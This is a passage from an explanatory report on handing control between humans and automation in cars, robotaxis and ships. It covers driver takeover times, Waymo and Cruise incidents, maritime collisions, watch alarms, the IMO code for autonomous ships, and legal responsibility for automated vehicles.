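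Inagaki doubts that monitoring the driver can help much at level 3. A level 2 car can reasonably warn a driver who looks away, but a level 3 driver is allowed to look away, so it is unclear what would count as an unsuitable state. He proposes instead that the car slow down when it issues the takeover request and check for braking or steering. Slowing down makes the situation safer, and the driver's reaction shows whether they are ready to drive. If the driver doesn't react within a set time, the car stops itself.

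A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway is still a hazard, especially at night, and a driver behind it may be supervising a level 2 system that ignores stationary vehicles. The 2023 version's provisions on lane changes therefore matter, because a car that can change lane may be able to reach the hard shoulder.

UNECE's vehicle forum has also adopted a wider framework for automated driving. AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must run a safety management system throughout the product's life and test it by credible methods, including simulation and track tests. The framework includes monitoring of cars on the road.

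### How long do drivers take?

Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation, most of them in simulators. Drivers first responded after 2.7 seconds on average, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, if they were looking at something other than the road, or if the request to take over was only visual. They were faster when the situation was urgent and when they had already taken over once in the experiment.

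The last finding makes it harder to apply these experiments to ordinary driving, because many of them ask each participant to take over several times in an hour, while an owner might receive a request once a month. Participants also expect something to happen, as the pilots in simulator tests did.

Drivers who are in no hurry can take much longer. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control with no emergency ahead. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions. Designers have to plan for these slow drivers too, not just for the median.

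Drivers who respond quickly do not always respond well. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave some drivers 5 seconds' warning of an obstacle and others 7. Those with 5 seconds decided sooner, but they checked their mirrors less and braked more. Zeeb and colleagues (2016) found that distraction hardly changed how quickly drivers got their hands back on the wheel, but distracted drivers then drove less well. Drivers can return their hands and feet to the controls by reflex while still working out what is happening.

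Drivers take even longer to regain full control. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. The 10 seconds in Regulation 157 therefore look long enough for most people to take the wheel but too short for many of them to be driving normally. This may not matter on a straight, empty motorway, but it would if the car handed over at the start of a narrow lane through roadworks.

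Körber and colleagues (2016) compared 36 younger and 36 older drivers and found that traffic made takeovers slower and worse, but age made little difference to takeover time. The older drivers braked harder and more often, and kept further from the obstacle. Operator quality in this task seems to depend less on reflexes than on what the driver was doing just before the takeover.

A safe handover also depends on whether the driver can tell why the car is handing over control. Matsuo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine cases in which a driver can see several possible reasons for a request and hesitates over which one applies. Telling the driver the reason may help. A message such as "Take over, lane closed ahead" saves the driver from searching for the problem, which is part of what TCAS does for pilots when it tells them to climb.

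The effect of losing practice is harder to measure, because few people would agree to stop driving for a year, but an old laboratory experiment gives some idea. Ammons and colleagues (1958) taught people to keep a model aeroplane level and on target, then brought some of them back after one or two years. They were worse at first but recovered after about 15 minutes of practice. That is encouraging for someone returning to driving after a break, but a driver asked to take over from an automated car does not have 15 minutes to practise.

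### Steering together instead of taking turns

One way to avoid the difficulty of a handover is for the driver and car to share control of the steering throughout, as they already do in a simple way when a lane-keeping system nudges the wheel. The driver then feels the car's steering inputs through the wheel.

Sharing the steering between car and driver can make a system failure easier to handle. Suppose a bend requires a turning force of 3 newton-metres on the wheel, with the car supplying 2 and the driver 1. If the system fails, the driver feels the wheel become heavier and has to supply all 3. The driver is already looking at the road with both hands on the wheel, so there is no takeover time in the usual sense. If the car had been steering alone, the driver would have had to go from 0 to 3, perhaps while holding a phone.

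In the same example, if the system misreads the lane markings and pulls 2 newton-metres the wrong way, the driver must apply 5 to stay on course. A driver who trusts the system may let it steer the car off course. Critics also say that shared control improves driving only slightly compared with manual steering, and that it doesn't give the driver the rest that buyers of level 3 cars are paying for.

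The better choice probably depends on the road. On a simple road such as a quiet motorway, where the car can do the whole job, taking turns works well and constant joint steering would be tiresome. In moderately complicated traffic, where the car is often right but not reliable enough to drive unsupervised, keeping the driver involved is more beneficial. Neither arrangement helps much in a city centre if the car misinterprets most of its sensor data.

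Inagaki and Sheridan suggested using shared control during the handover itself, and Takahiro Wada and colleagues have worked on a mode that connects automated and manual driving in this way. The car would keep some force on the wheel after the driver takes hold of it, then reduce that force as the driver steers well. This could help with the 35 to 40 seconds of unsteady steering. It wouldn't help a driver who never touches the wheel, so the car would still need to be able to stop by itself.

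### Level 2 and level 3 on the road

Most cars that steer themselves are level 2, and their crashes often involve drivers who had time to act. In 2024 the US regulator NHTSA finished an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that identified 59 crashes in which an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard for at least 5 seconds, and in 19 of them for at least 10. By the earlier calculation for a stopped car, 5 seconds is ample for an attentive driver, even at 130 km/h. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings to inattentive drivers, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the changes were enough.

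In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating about 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, the more capable system, after reports that cars had run red lights or entered the wrong lane. In such cases the driver may have much less than 5 seconds to respond. If a car stops properly at a red light and then sets off while the light is still red, the driver has no reason to intervene until the car moves.

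The problem affects more than one manufacturer. NHTSA also investigated Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways, after two fatal collisions with stationary vehicles at night. Ford had designed the cruise control not to respond to stationary objects at 62 mph and above, to avoid false braking. The driver was supposed to respond instead, at the speeds where this is hardest. In 2024 the IIHS reported little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, although it had found such evidence for automatic emergency braking.

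Level 3 cars have been rare. From 2021, Honda leased 100 cars in Japan with a system for traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, at first for speeds up to 60 km/h and later up to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, shelved its own system in 2025. In January 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because few customers wanted it and it was expensive to make.

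Other companies and governments were moving towards level 3 automation instead. In December 2025, China approved its first two level 3 models for use at limited speeds on particular roads in Beijing and Chongqing. General Motors has announced a system for 2028 that will let drivers take their eyes off the road.

There are too few level 3 cars, and they have driven too little, for their crash rates to mean much. Their commercial record is easier to interpret. A system that works only in slow motorway traffic, and may require the driver to take over at any time, saves the driver little effort. In 2018, Inagaki asked whether anyone could concentrate on work or relax while having to be ready to take over.

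### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

Driverless taxis avoid the handover by having no driver. They are level 4, so the car must reach a minimal risk condition without help from its passengers. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in early 2026.

In an ambiguous situation, such as an unusual road closure, a Waymo car can still send a question to a remote human assistant, who sees its camera images and answers or suggests a path. The car keeps driving itself and can reject the suggestion. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars.

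This changes both of Inagaki's factors. The company selects and trains the assistants, and they get far more practice than the owner of a level 3 car because they answer such questions all day. Because the car can wait, the assistants don't have to respond within seconds. No assistant could prevent a collision 2 seconds away, and the system does not rely on one to do so.

Remote assistance is weakest when many cars need help at once. Suppose each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Answering them would keep 25 assistants fully busy. At three questions an hour, the work would require 75 assistants, and a staff of 70 would fall steadily further behind. A similar surge occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars sent a flood of requests to confirm that junctions were safe to cross, and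 some blocked traffic while they waited for answers.

Stopping is not always safe either, nor is pulling over. In October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, as a car might to reach a minimal risk condition, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). A human driver would probably have known she was under the car. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

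Waymo's overall safety figures are nevertheless good. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's later figures, for 127 million miles up to September 2025, show about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles.

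Waymo supplied much of this data, and serious crashes are so rare that the margin of error is wide. The figures are also weak evidence about deaths, because human drivers in the United States cause only about one fatal crash per 80 million miles. Waymo decides where and when its cars operate, which limits the weather and destinations they encounter. Even so, several independent measures show a difference in the same direction, and it is much larger than any that researchers have found for level 2.

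Regulators have continued to find faults. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its taxis repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to below 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car should have been going more slowly so close to a school.

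## What form does human-centred automation take on ships?

Ships' officers are qualified professionals, and in the open sea they usually have minutes to avoid another ship. Both of Inagaki's factors therefore favour leaving the officer in command. Yet ships with qualified crews and plenty of time still hit other vessels and run aground. Inagaki uses a ship as an example to argue that professionals sometimes need a machine to act for them.

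### Accidents with time to spare

Inagaki's example is a collision before dawn on 28 September 2005, about 40 km off Hokkaido in northern Japan. The Zim Asia, a 41,507-ton container ship, struck the Shinsei Maru No. 3, a 19-ton fishing boat. The boat capsized and seven of its eight crew died, according to The Japan Times' *Inquiry requested for ocean collision* (2006). Inagaki cites a news report that a collision alarm sounded but the second officer and the lookout did not take the measures needed to prevent the collision. Police said the two were monitoring the alarm system while the captain slept, according to Port2Port's *Police arrested captain crew of Zim ship that collided with Japanese boat*.

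The ship therefore had two people on watch and a working alarm, and it is unclear why neither person acted. They may have dismissed the alarm, since collision alarms near fishing grounds can sound repeatedly for boats that pass safely. The request for an official inquiry also named the boat's owner, so the container ship may not have been solely at fault.

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. US investigators found that the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose about an hour after departure. The receiver switched to estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed, and signalled this only with small letters on its display and a brief alarm. The autopilot steered by these estimates for about 34 hours, without correcting for wind and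 current.

The officers had more than a day to notice, but the error grew by only half a mile an hour. A second navigation receiver showed the correct position, but nobody compared it with the first. Near the coast, one officer mistook one buoy for another, and a second officer reported passing a buoy he had not seen. Investigators blamed over-reliance on the automation, poor training in its use and poor design. The officers could navigate, but they did not know the system had stopped doing so. Inagaki's first layer of support, a display that makes the machine's state clear, would have suited this case better than automatic action.

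The NCL Salten, a 135-metre container ship, ran aground near Trondheim, Norway, in May 2025 while its second officer was alone and asleep. *Second Officer Charged in Containership's Grounding Near Norwegian Home* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the ship was travelling at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. None of the 16 crew was hurt. The news agency NTB reported that the ship had not changed course as it should have on entering the fjord (CBS News, 2025).

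Two months earlier, the container ship Solong had hit an anchored tanker, the Stena Immaculate, off the east coast of England at 16 knots. The collision killed Mark Pernia, a seaman on the Solong. The master, who had been at sea for 40 years, was alone on watch. He had taken over about eight hours after his last duty on the bridge, according to IMarEST's *Watchkeeping in spotlight after Solong and Stena Immaculate disaster*. The Crown Prosecution Service said that the ship's systems had shown the collision course for more than 30 minutes and that the tanker was visible to the naked eye for 12 minutes.

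The 12 minutes may be an overestimate. A ship covers 3.2 nautical miles in that time at 16 knots, but British investigators put visibility in the area at 0.25 to 2 miles (gCaptain's *Solong and Stena Immaculate Interim Report*). If the Solong had to move 300 metres sideways to miss the tanker, it would have needed about 1.8 minutes on a heading 20 degrees off its course, plus perhaps half a minute to begin the turn. Sighting the tanker at 2 miles would have left enough time, at 7.5 minutes, but sighting it at a quarter of a mile would have left only 56 seconds. However, the master also had radar, and 30 minutes was ample time to avoid the tanker.

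On the evidence at his manslaughter trial, the master either failed to notice the danger or saw the tanker and then handled the ship incompetently without raising an alarm. The judge, Baker (2026), in *R v Vladimir Motin*, preferred the first explanation. That finding rules out a shortage of time but does not establish what the master was doing instead of keeping a lookout.

The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) had found similar failures in 66 accidents it reviewed in 2004. A third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night, and about two-thirds of the vessels in collisions were not keeping a proper lookout.

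Some officers look but misjudge what they see. The second officer of the Sinokor Incheon used radar lines that project where each vessel will be after a chosen time if it keeps its course and speed. The Toshimaru's line ended behind his own ship's, so he thought there was no danger and stopped watching the other vessel. The two collided and the Toshimaru's skipper died, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board. The lines show the vessels' projected positions at only one moment, so a small gap between their ends is not a good enough reason to stop watching.

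In most of these accidents, nobody with the skill to avoid the accident was paying attention to the danger, and lack of time does not clearly explain any of them. Inagaki's factors can account for this, because operator quality includes the operator's fitness when needed. Certification does not guarantee that fitness, since a certified officer can still fall asleep. Slow-moving traffic may make the problem worse, because it gives officers time to respond but also long periods in which nothing happens. Pinsent Masons reports that the MAIB has called for the industry to "radically rethink the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age".

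### A system that steers if the officer does nothing

Kayano and colleagues described a possible remedy in 2004, a collision avoidance system developed with support from Japan's transport ministry. By Inagaki's account, it works in stages:

1. It detects other vessels through AIS and a set of image sensors, and marks them on a head-up display for the officer.
2. If there is a danger of collision, it shows the most feasible route to avoid it.
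3. If the officer approves the route, the system steers the ship along it.
4. If the officer takes no proper action and a certain condition is met, the system takes control and keeps the ship a set distance from the danger.

Inagaki places the system at levels 4 and 6 of Sheridan's scale. The third stage fits level 5 better, because the computer carries out its suggestion once the human approves. The officer remains in command during the first three stages and arguably during part of the fourth.

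A veto period is much more useful on a ship than in a car. In the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on, the officer had 6 minutes before a 60-degree turn became necessary. The system could wait for most of that time before acting, so an officer who was awake could easily stop it. But if it took over after 3 minutes, a 30-degree turn would be enough. The designer therefore has to weigh giving the officer more time against making a gentler turn.

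The system might have prevented the collision off Hokkaido if it had detected the fishing boat. International rules do not require AIS on a boat of 19 tons, so detection would have depended on the image sensors or radar. The Solong hit a large tanker at anchor, which would have been easier to detect. The system could have saved the NCL Salten only if it treated the shore as an obstacle, as well as other vessels. On the Royal Majesty, a system that relied on the same GPS receiver would also have been wrong about where the shore was.

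A harder problem is that doing nothing may be the right action. Under the international collision rules, when two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard (right) side must normally give way, and the other must keep its course and speed. The second vessel may act once it is apparent that the first is not giving way, and must act once the first can no longer prevent the collision alone. An officer who holds course may therefore be asleep or obeying the rules. Inaction is much less ambiguous when a fighter pilot does not pull up seconds before hitting the ground.

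The system could prompt the officer to confirm that they mean to hold course. A tired officer might press the button out of habit, but the response, or lack of one, would at least show whether the officer was awake.

### Waking somebody else

Most merchant ships already carry a bridge navigational watch alarm system, which checks whether the officer is awake. If it detects no activity, such as a button press, within a set interval, it alerts more and more people in stages. The IMO, the United Nations agency for shipping, set these stages in 2002.

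| Time without a response | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 to 12 minutes, as set by the crew | A light flashes on the bridge |
| 15 seconds more | An alarm sounds on the bridge |
| 15 seconds more | An alarm sounds where the master or a backup officer is |
| 90 seconds more (up to 3 minutes on larger ships) | An alarm calls other crew members who can help |

If the officer on watch does not respond, the watch alarm calls another officer rather than taking control of the rudder, so a human stays in command throughout. Sheridan's scale has no level for this because it describes one human and one computer. This method requires a spare officer and enough time for that officer to reach the bridge. A car usually has neither, and an airliner's second pilot is normally already in the cockpit.

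The alarm's delay matters in narrow water. Suppose an officer falls asleep just after resetting a 12-minute timer. At 16 knots, the ship travels 3.3 nautical miles before the alarm sounds in the master's cabin, and the master still has to get up, reach the bridge and work out where the ship is. With a 3-minute timer, the distance is 0.9 nautical miles. A long interval may be safe in the open ocean but too long to help in a fjord, while a 3-minute timer interrupts an alert officer 20 times an hour.

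Crews can also switch the alarm off. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that an official inspection confirmed the NCL Salten's alarm was off when the ship ran aground. The Solong's master routinely sailed with his off, knowingly breaching SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. Baker called him "a serious accident waiting to happen" but did not find that the alarm would have prevented the collision. It probably would have helped if he was asleep, but if he was awake and absorbed in something else, he could have kept resetting it without looking up.

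The smallest ships may not need to have a watch alarm. In 2014 the skipper of the Nora Victoria, a small cargo ship, fell asleep and the ship ran aground off Norway. Rules required watch alarms on larger cargo ships but not on those below 150 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on marine accident with Nora Victoria* (2015) recommended a similar safeguard for smaller ships.

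A second person on the bridge is an older safeguard, and companies can let that lapse too. The container ship Godafoss ran aground in Norway in 2011 with one person on the bridge, although its written procedures required at least two. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on investigation into marine accident M/V Godafoss V2pm7 grounding in Løperen* (2012) found that the company's safety management had not detected this. The Maritime Executive's *UK Reports Says Neither Ship Had Lookouts Despite Patchy Visibility* quotes investigators as finding that neither the Solong nor the tanker had a dedicated lookout.

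The watch alarm and Kayano's system complement each other. The alarm checks on the officer but does not monitor traffic, so it would not have helped off Hokkaido, where two people were on watch. Kayano's system does monitor traffic, though it cannot determine why an officer is holding course. A ship with both could call the master as soon as it detected a danger and no response, and steer only if nobody reached the bridge in time.

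### Trials in Norway and Japan

If software can avoid other ships, owners may ask whether the officer needs to be on board. The Yara Birkeland, an 80-metre electric container ship designed to sail eventually without a crew, began commercial service in southern Norway in 2022. It carried a crew at first while its owner and the technology company Kongsberg tested its autonomous systems. Two electric vessels built for the grocery distributor ASKO, which are also designed to become crewless, carry lorry trailers across the Oslo fjord. The routes are short and fixed, so engineers can learn their hazards in detail.

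Japan has tried longer voyages in busier water. In 2022 the container ship Suzaka sailed about 790 km from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back, mostly under automatic control, in a programme funded by the Nippon Foundation. A crew stayed on board, and a shore centre monitored the voyage. In December 2025 the Olympia Dream Seto, a ferry between Okayama and the island of Shodoshima, began commercial service with an autonomous navigation system and a crew to supervise it.

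These voyages show that software can handle much of ordinary navigation, but they are weak evidence about emergencies, because a crew was there to correct mistakes and serious accidents are too rare to appear in a few voyages. The IMO says fully crewless or remotely operated ships are still few, though more are in testing (PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026)). Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, writes that the industry has shifted its attention from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei works for ABS, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that they meet them.

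### The international code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 the IMO adopted its first safety code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and covers cargo ships, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. It therefore doesn't cover the passenger ferries in the Japanese trials. The code is not yet mandatory, but the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

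The text appears in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). It asks for "human-centred design", by which it means making systems usable for the people who work with them. Its provisions on command are closer to Billings's principles:

- Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it in every mode of operation and can intervene when necessary.
- The master may work on shore, but should be on board if anyone else is.
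- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time.
- The master should approve the voyage plan before the navigation system uses it.
- The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, independent of that system and immediate in effect.
- Only one location should be able to control the ship at any moment.

The override provision would help a human end the kind of conflict with the automation that contributed to the crash at Nagoya. Under the code, remote operators should also hold qualifications at least equal to those that international rules require of seafarers, and have extra training in remote operation.

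If the ship can no longer stay within the conditions its designers specified, it should enter a planned "fallback state" and tell the crew or remote operators. Depending on where it is, the ship could stop, anchor or hold position. This is similar to a car's minimal risk condition, but a ship cannot always find a safe place to stop. A ship without power, 200 metres from rocks and carried towards them by a 1-knot current, would reach them in about six and a half minutes.

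The code says that the people responsible should "always be able and prepared" to take over from autonomous functions without risk to the task, and that they should first have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation. It does not say how many minutes count as ample, and a system cannot guarantee ample time after a sudden steering failure in a channel. Either the operator must already be following the ship closely, which removes much of the benefit of automation, or the ship must keep itself safe until the operator is ready.

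### Collision rules written for people

Under the code, autonomous ships get no privileges and must follow the same 1972 collision rules as other vessels. These rules rely on judgement. They require vessels to keep a lookout by sight and hearing, move at a safe speed, and act "in ample time" and with good seamanship. They also allow a vessel to depart from the rules if necessary to avoid immediate danger.

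A programmer has to turn these phrases into numbers. Suppose one designer sets the passing distance at one mile and another sets it at half a mile. By the formula used earlier for two ships closing head-on at 30 knots, the first designer's ship must complete a 60-degree turn 4 minutes before the projected collision, while the second's can wait until 2 minutes before. An officer on the approaching ship who expects a turn by the 4-minute mark may conclude that the second designer's ship has not detected the danger, and begin an unexpected manoeuvre.

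Such misunderstandings already cause accidents between human crews. The container ship Bai Chay Bridge collided with a fishing vessel off Katsuura, Japan. The container ship's third officer was not keeping a proper lookout on the radar, and the fishing vessel's skipper was not properly following the container ship's movements. The skipper thought the vessels might collide and turned to starboard. The Japan Transport Safety Board concluded that this turn led to the collision.

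TCAS avoids this problem in the air by coordinating the two aircraft's manoeuvres. Ships have no equivalent, so their officers rely on the rules, sound signals and radio. For many years, autonomous ships will mostly meet ships with human officers.

Fixed distances in the rules would make machines more predictable, but ships that can easily stay a mile apart in the open ocean cannot do so in many harbours. Thomas Porathe, a researcher based in Norway, favours making autonomous ships' intentions visible to others. A ship could broadcast its planned route, for example, so that an officer on another ship would know when to expect a turn that had not yet begun. This extends Billings's principle, that each party must know what the other intends, to the crews of other ships.

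### Comparing the deadline with the operator

Whether a human has ample time can be expressed as a comparison. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2022), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, use two quantities:

- The response deadline is how long it will be before a human may need to be in control.
- The maximum response time is the longest that a human could take to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act.

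The operator can safely do something else as long as:

response deadline > maximum response time

The system keeps recalculating the deadline and calls the operator before the time left falls to the maximum response time. If less time than that is already left, the operator must be at the controls and paying attention, or the ship must be able to cope by itself.

This resembles the earlier calculation of the operator's margin, *A* − *V* − *H*. If another ship is the problem, the response deadline is *A* − *V*, the time available minus the time the operator's ship needs to get clear. The maximum response time is the longest acceptable value of *H*. The automation's limits can also set the deadline, for example when the ship is 40 minutes from a harbour entrance that the automation cannot handle.

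The table uses invented situations to compare two possible backups. An operator at a desk on shore needs up to 3 minutes to respond, and a master asleep on board needs up to 10.

| Situation | Response deadline | Operator on shore | Master asleep on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour entrance that the system cannot handle | 40 min | In time | In time |
| Ship 12 miles ahead, closing at 30 knots, 6 minutes needed to get clear | 18 min | In time | In time |
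| The same ship, first detected at 6 miles | 6 min | In time | Too late |
| Steering fails at 8 knots, 200 metres from the bank | Under 1 min | Too late | Too late |

The operator's training is the same in every row, but the rows differ in whether a particular person can be ready soon enough, so the designer can choose who should be on duty for each part of a voyage. This makes Inagaki's idea of situation-adaptive autonomy easier to apply, because the trigger is a time that engineers can estimate and test. It also gives regulators a way to define "ample".

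The weakness is that the machine must predict its own difficulties. It can predict a harbour entrance, but if its detector misses a fishing boat, it will keep showing a long deadline until the collision. A failure can also cut the deadline to almost nothing without warning. Rødseth and colleagues therefore tie the method to an operational envelope, which describes in advance what conditions the ship can handle and how people and machines divide the work. The quality of the comparison depends on the quality of that description. The IMO code also uses the term "operational envelope".

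### How long does a remote operator need?

Although the maximum response time is easy to define, it is hard to measure. Researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on drivers who take over from automation, but no comparable body of work exists for ships.

*Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology*, by Man, Lundh and MacKinnon, describes the most widely cited model of what the operator has to do. In this model, the psychologist Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. A remote operator may perceive what is there within seconds by looking at a screen, but projecting what will happen next takes longer and matters most for avoiding a collision.

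An experiment with road traffic gives an idea of the difference. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to reconstruct the positions and relative speeds of the cars. Accuracy about positions improved little once scenes lasted longer than 7 to 12 seconds, but accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20 seconds. They only had to reconstruct the scene, so a person who also had to choose a manoeuvre would need longer.

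Ships move so slowly across a screen that operators can hardly judge their speeds by eye, so they rely on the radar's calculations. Under IMO standards, a radar may take up to a minute after it starts tracking a vessel to show the trend of its motion, and up to 3 minutes to show its predicted motion accurately. The operator avoids that wait if the ship has already been tracking the vessel. If the ship alerts the operator because its sensors have failed, the operator may start with poor information.

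Officers at sea already hand over control several times a day, under rules that allow time for it. The officer coming on watch checks the ship's position, its course and nearby traffic before taking responsibility. If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the officers must postpone the handover until the manoeuvre is finished. An autonomous ship, by contrast, may call a human to take over because it has met a hazard.

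Supervising several ships adds to the delay. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned ships, envisaged one operator for six. Suppose each ship needs help for 10 minutes every 4 hours, at random. When one ship needs help, there is about a 19% chance that at least one of the other five already needs the operator (1 − (230 ÷ 240)⁵). The ship might have to wait 10 minutes or more, raising the maximum response time from 3 minutes to at least 13, which is too slow for the ship first detected at 6 miles. A second operator on call would cost money but would remove most of these delays. The IMO code partly accounts for this problem, since adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may require a review of that approval.

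A remote operator also loses information that an officer on the bridge gets without trying. The officer feels the ship roll, hears the engine change and notices the wind rising. Cameras and instruments can replace some of this, but only if the operator looks at them. Today's remote operators can draw on years at sea to interpret their screens. Under the IMO code, however, national authorities may count experience in a remote centre as equivalent to sea service when operators renew their certificates, so an operator could remain qualified for many years without going to sea.

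## Who is responsible when the machine takes control?

Under the IMO code, a human master remains responsible for an autonomous ship even while software is steering it. Billings's case for human command starts from the same assumption, that a person will have to answer for whatever goes wrong. The argument has three steps:

1. The human operator is responsible for safety.
2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they have no authority over.
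3. The operator must therefore have final authority, and the machine must not overrule the operator.

Few people would dispute the second step, but fairness requires only that authority and responsibility go together. A designer can ensure this by leaving authority with the operator, but a parliament can also do so by making someone else, such as the manufacturer, responsible. The argument leaves out this alternative because it takes the operator's responsibility as fixed.

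Inagaki and Sheridan object for a different reason. An operator who understands a situation perfectly may still have too little time to act. They write that it "may not be wise to blame the human" just because the human held all the authority. A driver who has one second and needs 1.5 to react cannot use that authority. If fairness depends on whether the driver could have prevented the crash, automatic braking takes away no authority the driver could have used.

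This reply works best when the machine does what the operator has failed to do. A machine that blocks the operator's action may remove a real chance of avoiding an accident, as in Inagaki's example of the driver swerving round a petrol tanker. Soft protection preserves some of that chance, though Inagaki says it gives the driver only "a slight chance" to act as the final authority.

Lack of time is not always an excuse, either. Under the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), drivers must choose a speed from which they can stop within the distance they can see. In the earlier example, a driver at 100 km/h needed 97 metres to stop and had only 83. If a bend had hidden the road beyond 83 metres, the driver should have been travelling at no more than about 90 km/h, and had time to slow down before the bend even though it was later too late to prevent the crash. Lack of time therefore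 fully excuses only people who did not cause the shortage themselves, such as the 737 MAX pilots, whose manual left out the system they were trying to counteract.

### The duty of command in the air, on the road and at sea

ICAO's *Annex 2* (2024), the international rules of the air, gives the pilot-in-command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft". The pilot-in-command is also responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", which covers times when a co-pilot or autopilot is flying. Pilots may break the rules if safety makes it absolutely necessary.

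These provisions on command do not mention machines that overrule the pilot, so they neither allow nor forbid them. Regulators approve such machines under separate aircraft design rules, so Airbus's hard limits can coexist with the pilot's final authority. The pilot also remains responsible for taking whatever action will best prevent a collision, including a manoeuvre that TCAS advises.

The road convention originally left less room for machines. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Inagaki concluded that warnings were fully compatible with this duty but automatic action was not. (Japan and the United States are not parties to the 1968 treaty, but they belong to an older one, from 1949, with a similar rule.)

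Two amendments have since relaxed the duty. The first took effect in March 2016, according to International Diplomat's *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*. Its text appears in *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), published in the Dutch treaty gazette, Tractatenblad. A system that influences how a vehicle drives now counts as compatible with the driver's duty if it meets UN technical rules or if the driver can override it or switch it off. A carmaker could therefore fit hard protection, with no override, if a UN regulation allowed it.

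The second amendment, in force since July 2022, covers cars that drive themselves for longer periods. UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) explains that the requirement for a driver counts as satisfied while a car is using an automated driving system that complies with national rules. This applies only in the country that made those rules, so no country has to accept driverless cars because its neighbour does. The amendment does not make the software a driver or specify who is responsible for what the car does.

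At sea, SOLAS forbids anyone, including the shipowner, to stop the master from taking a decision the master judges necessary for safety. The International Safety Management Code, which SOLAS makes mandatory, gives the master "overriding authority" on such matters. Both rules mainly protect the master from commercial pressure, such as an order to keep to schedule in a storm.

The 1972 collision rules place most duties on the vessel, not on a particular person. For example, "every vessel" must keep a proper lookout, so a machine can do part of the work without any change to the wording. But the rules do not excuse the owner, master or crew from the consequences of neglecting to comply.

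SOLAS allows automatic steering in heavy traffic, poor visibility and other hazardous situations only if the crew can take manual control immediately and a qualified helmsman is available without delay. Under international watchkeeping standards, the officer of the watch remains responsible when the master comes onto the bridge, until the master specifically takes over and both understand this. Automatic braking in a car takes effect without any such agreement with the driver.

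Of aviation, maritime and road law, only road law explicitly required the operator to stay in control continuously. The strictest wording therefore applied to drivers, who had the least training and usually the least time to respond.

### People who failed to supervise a machine

In March 2018 an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. US investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and failed to predict her path. When the software detected the emergency, with 1.2 seconds left, it waited another second because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent false braking. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

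At about 40 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs only 1.3 of those 5.6 seconds. Police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The investigators had also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive after it cut the staff in each car from two people to one.

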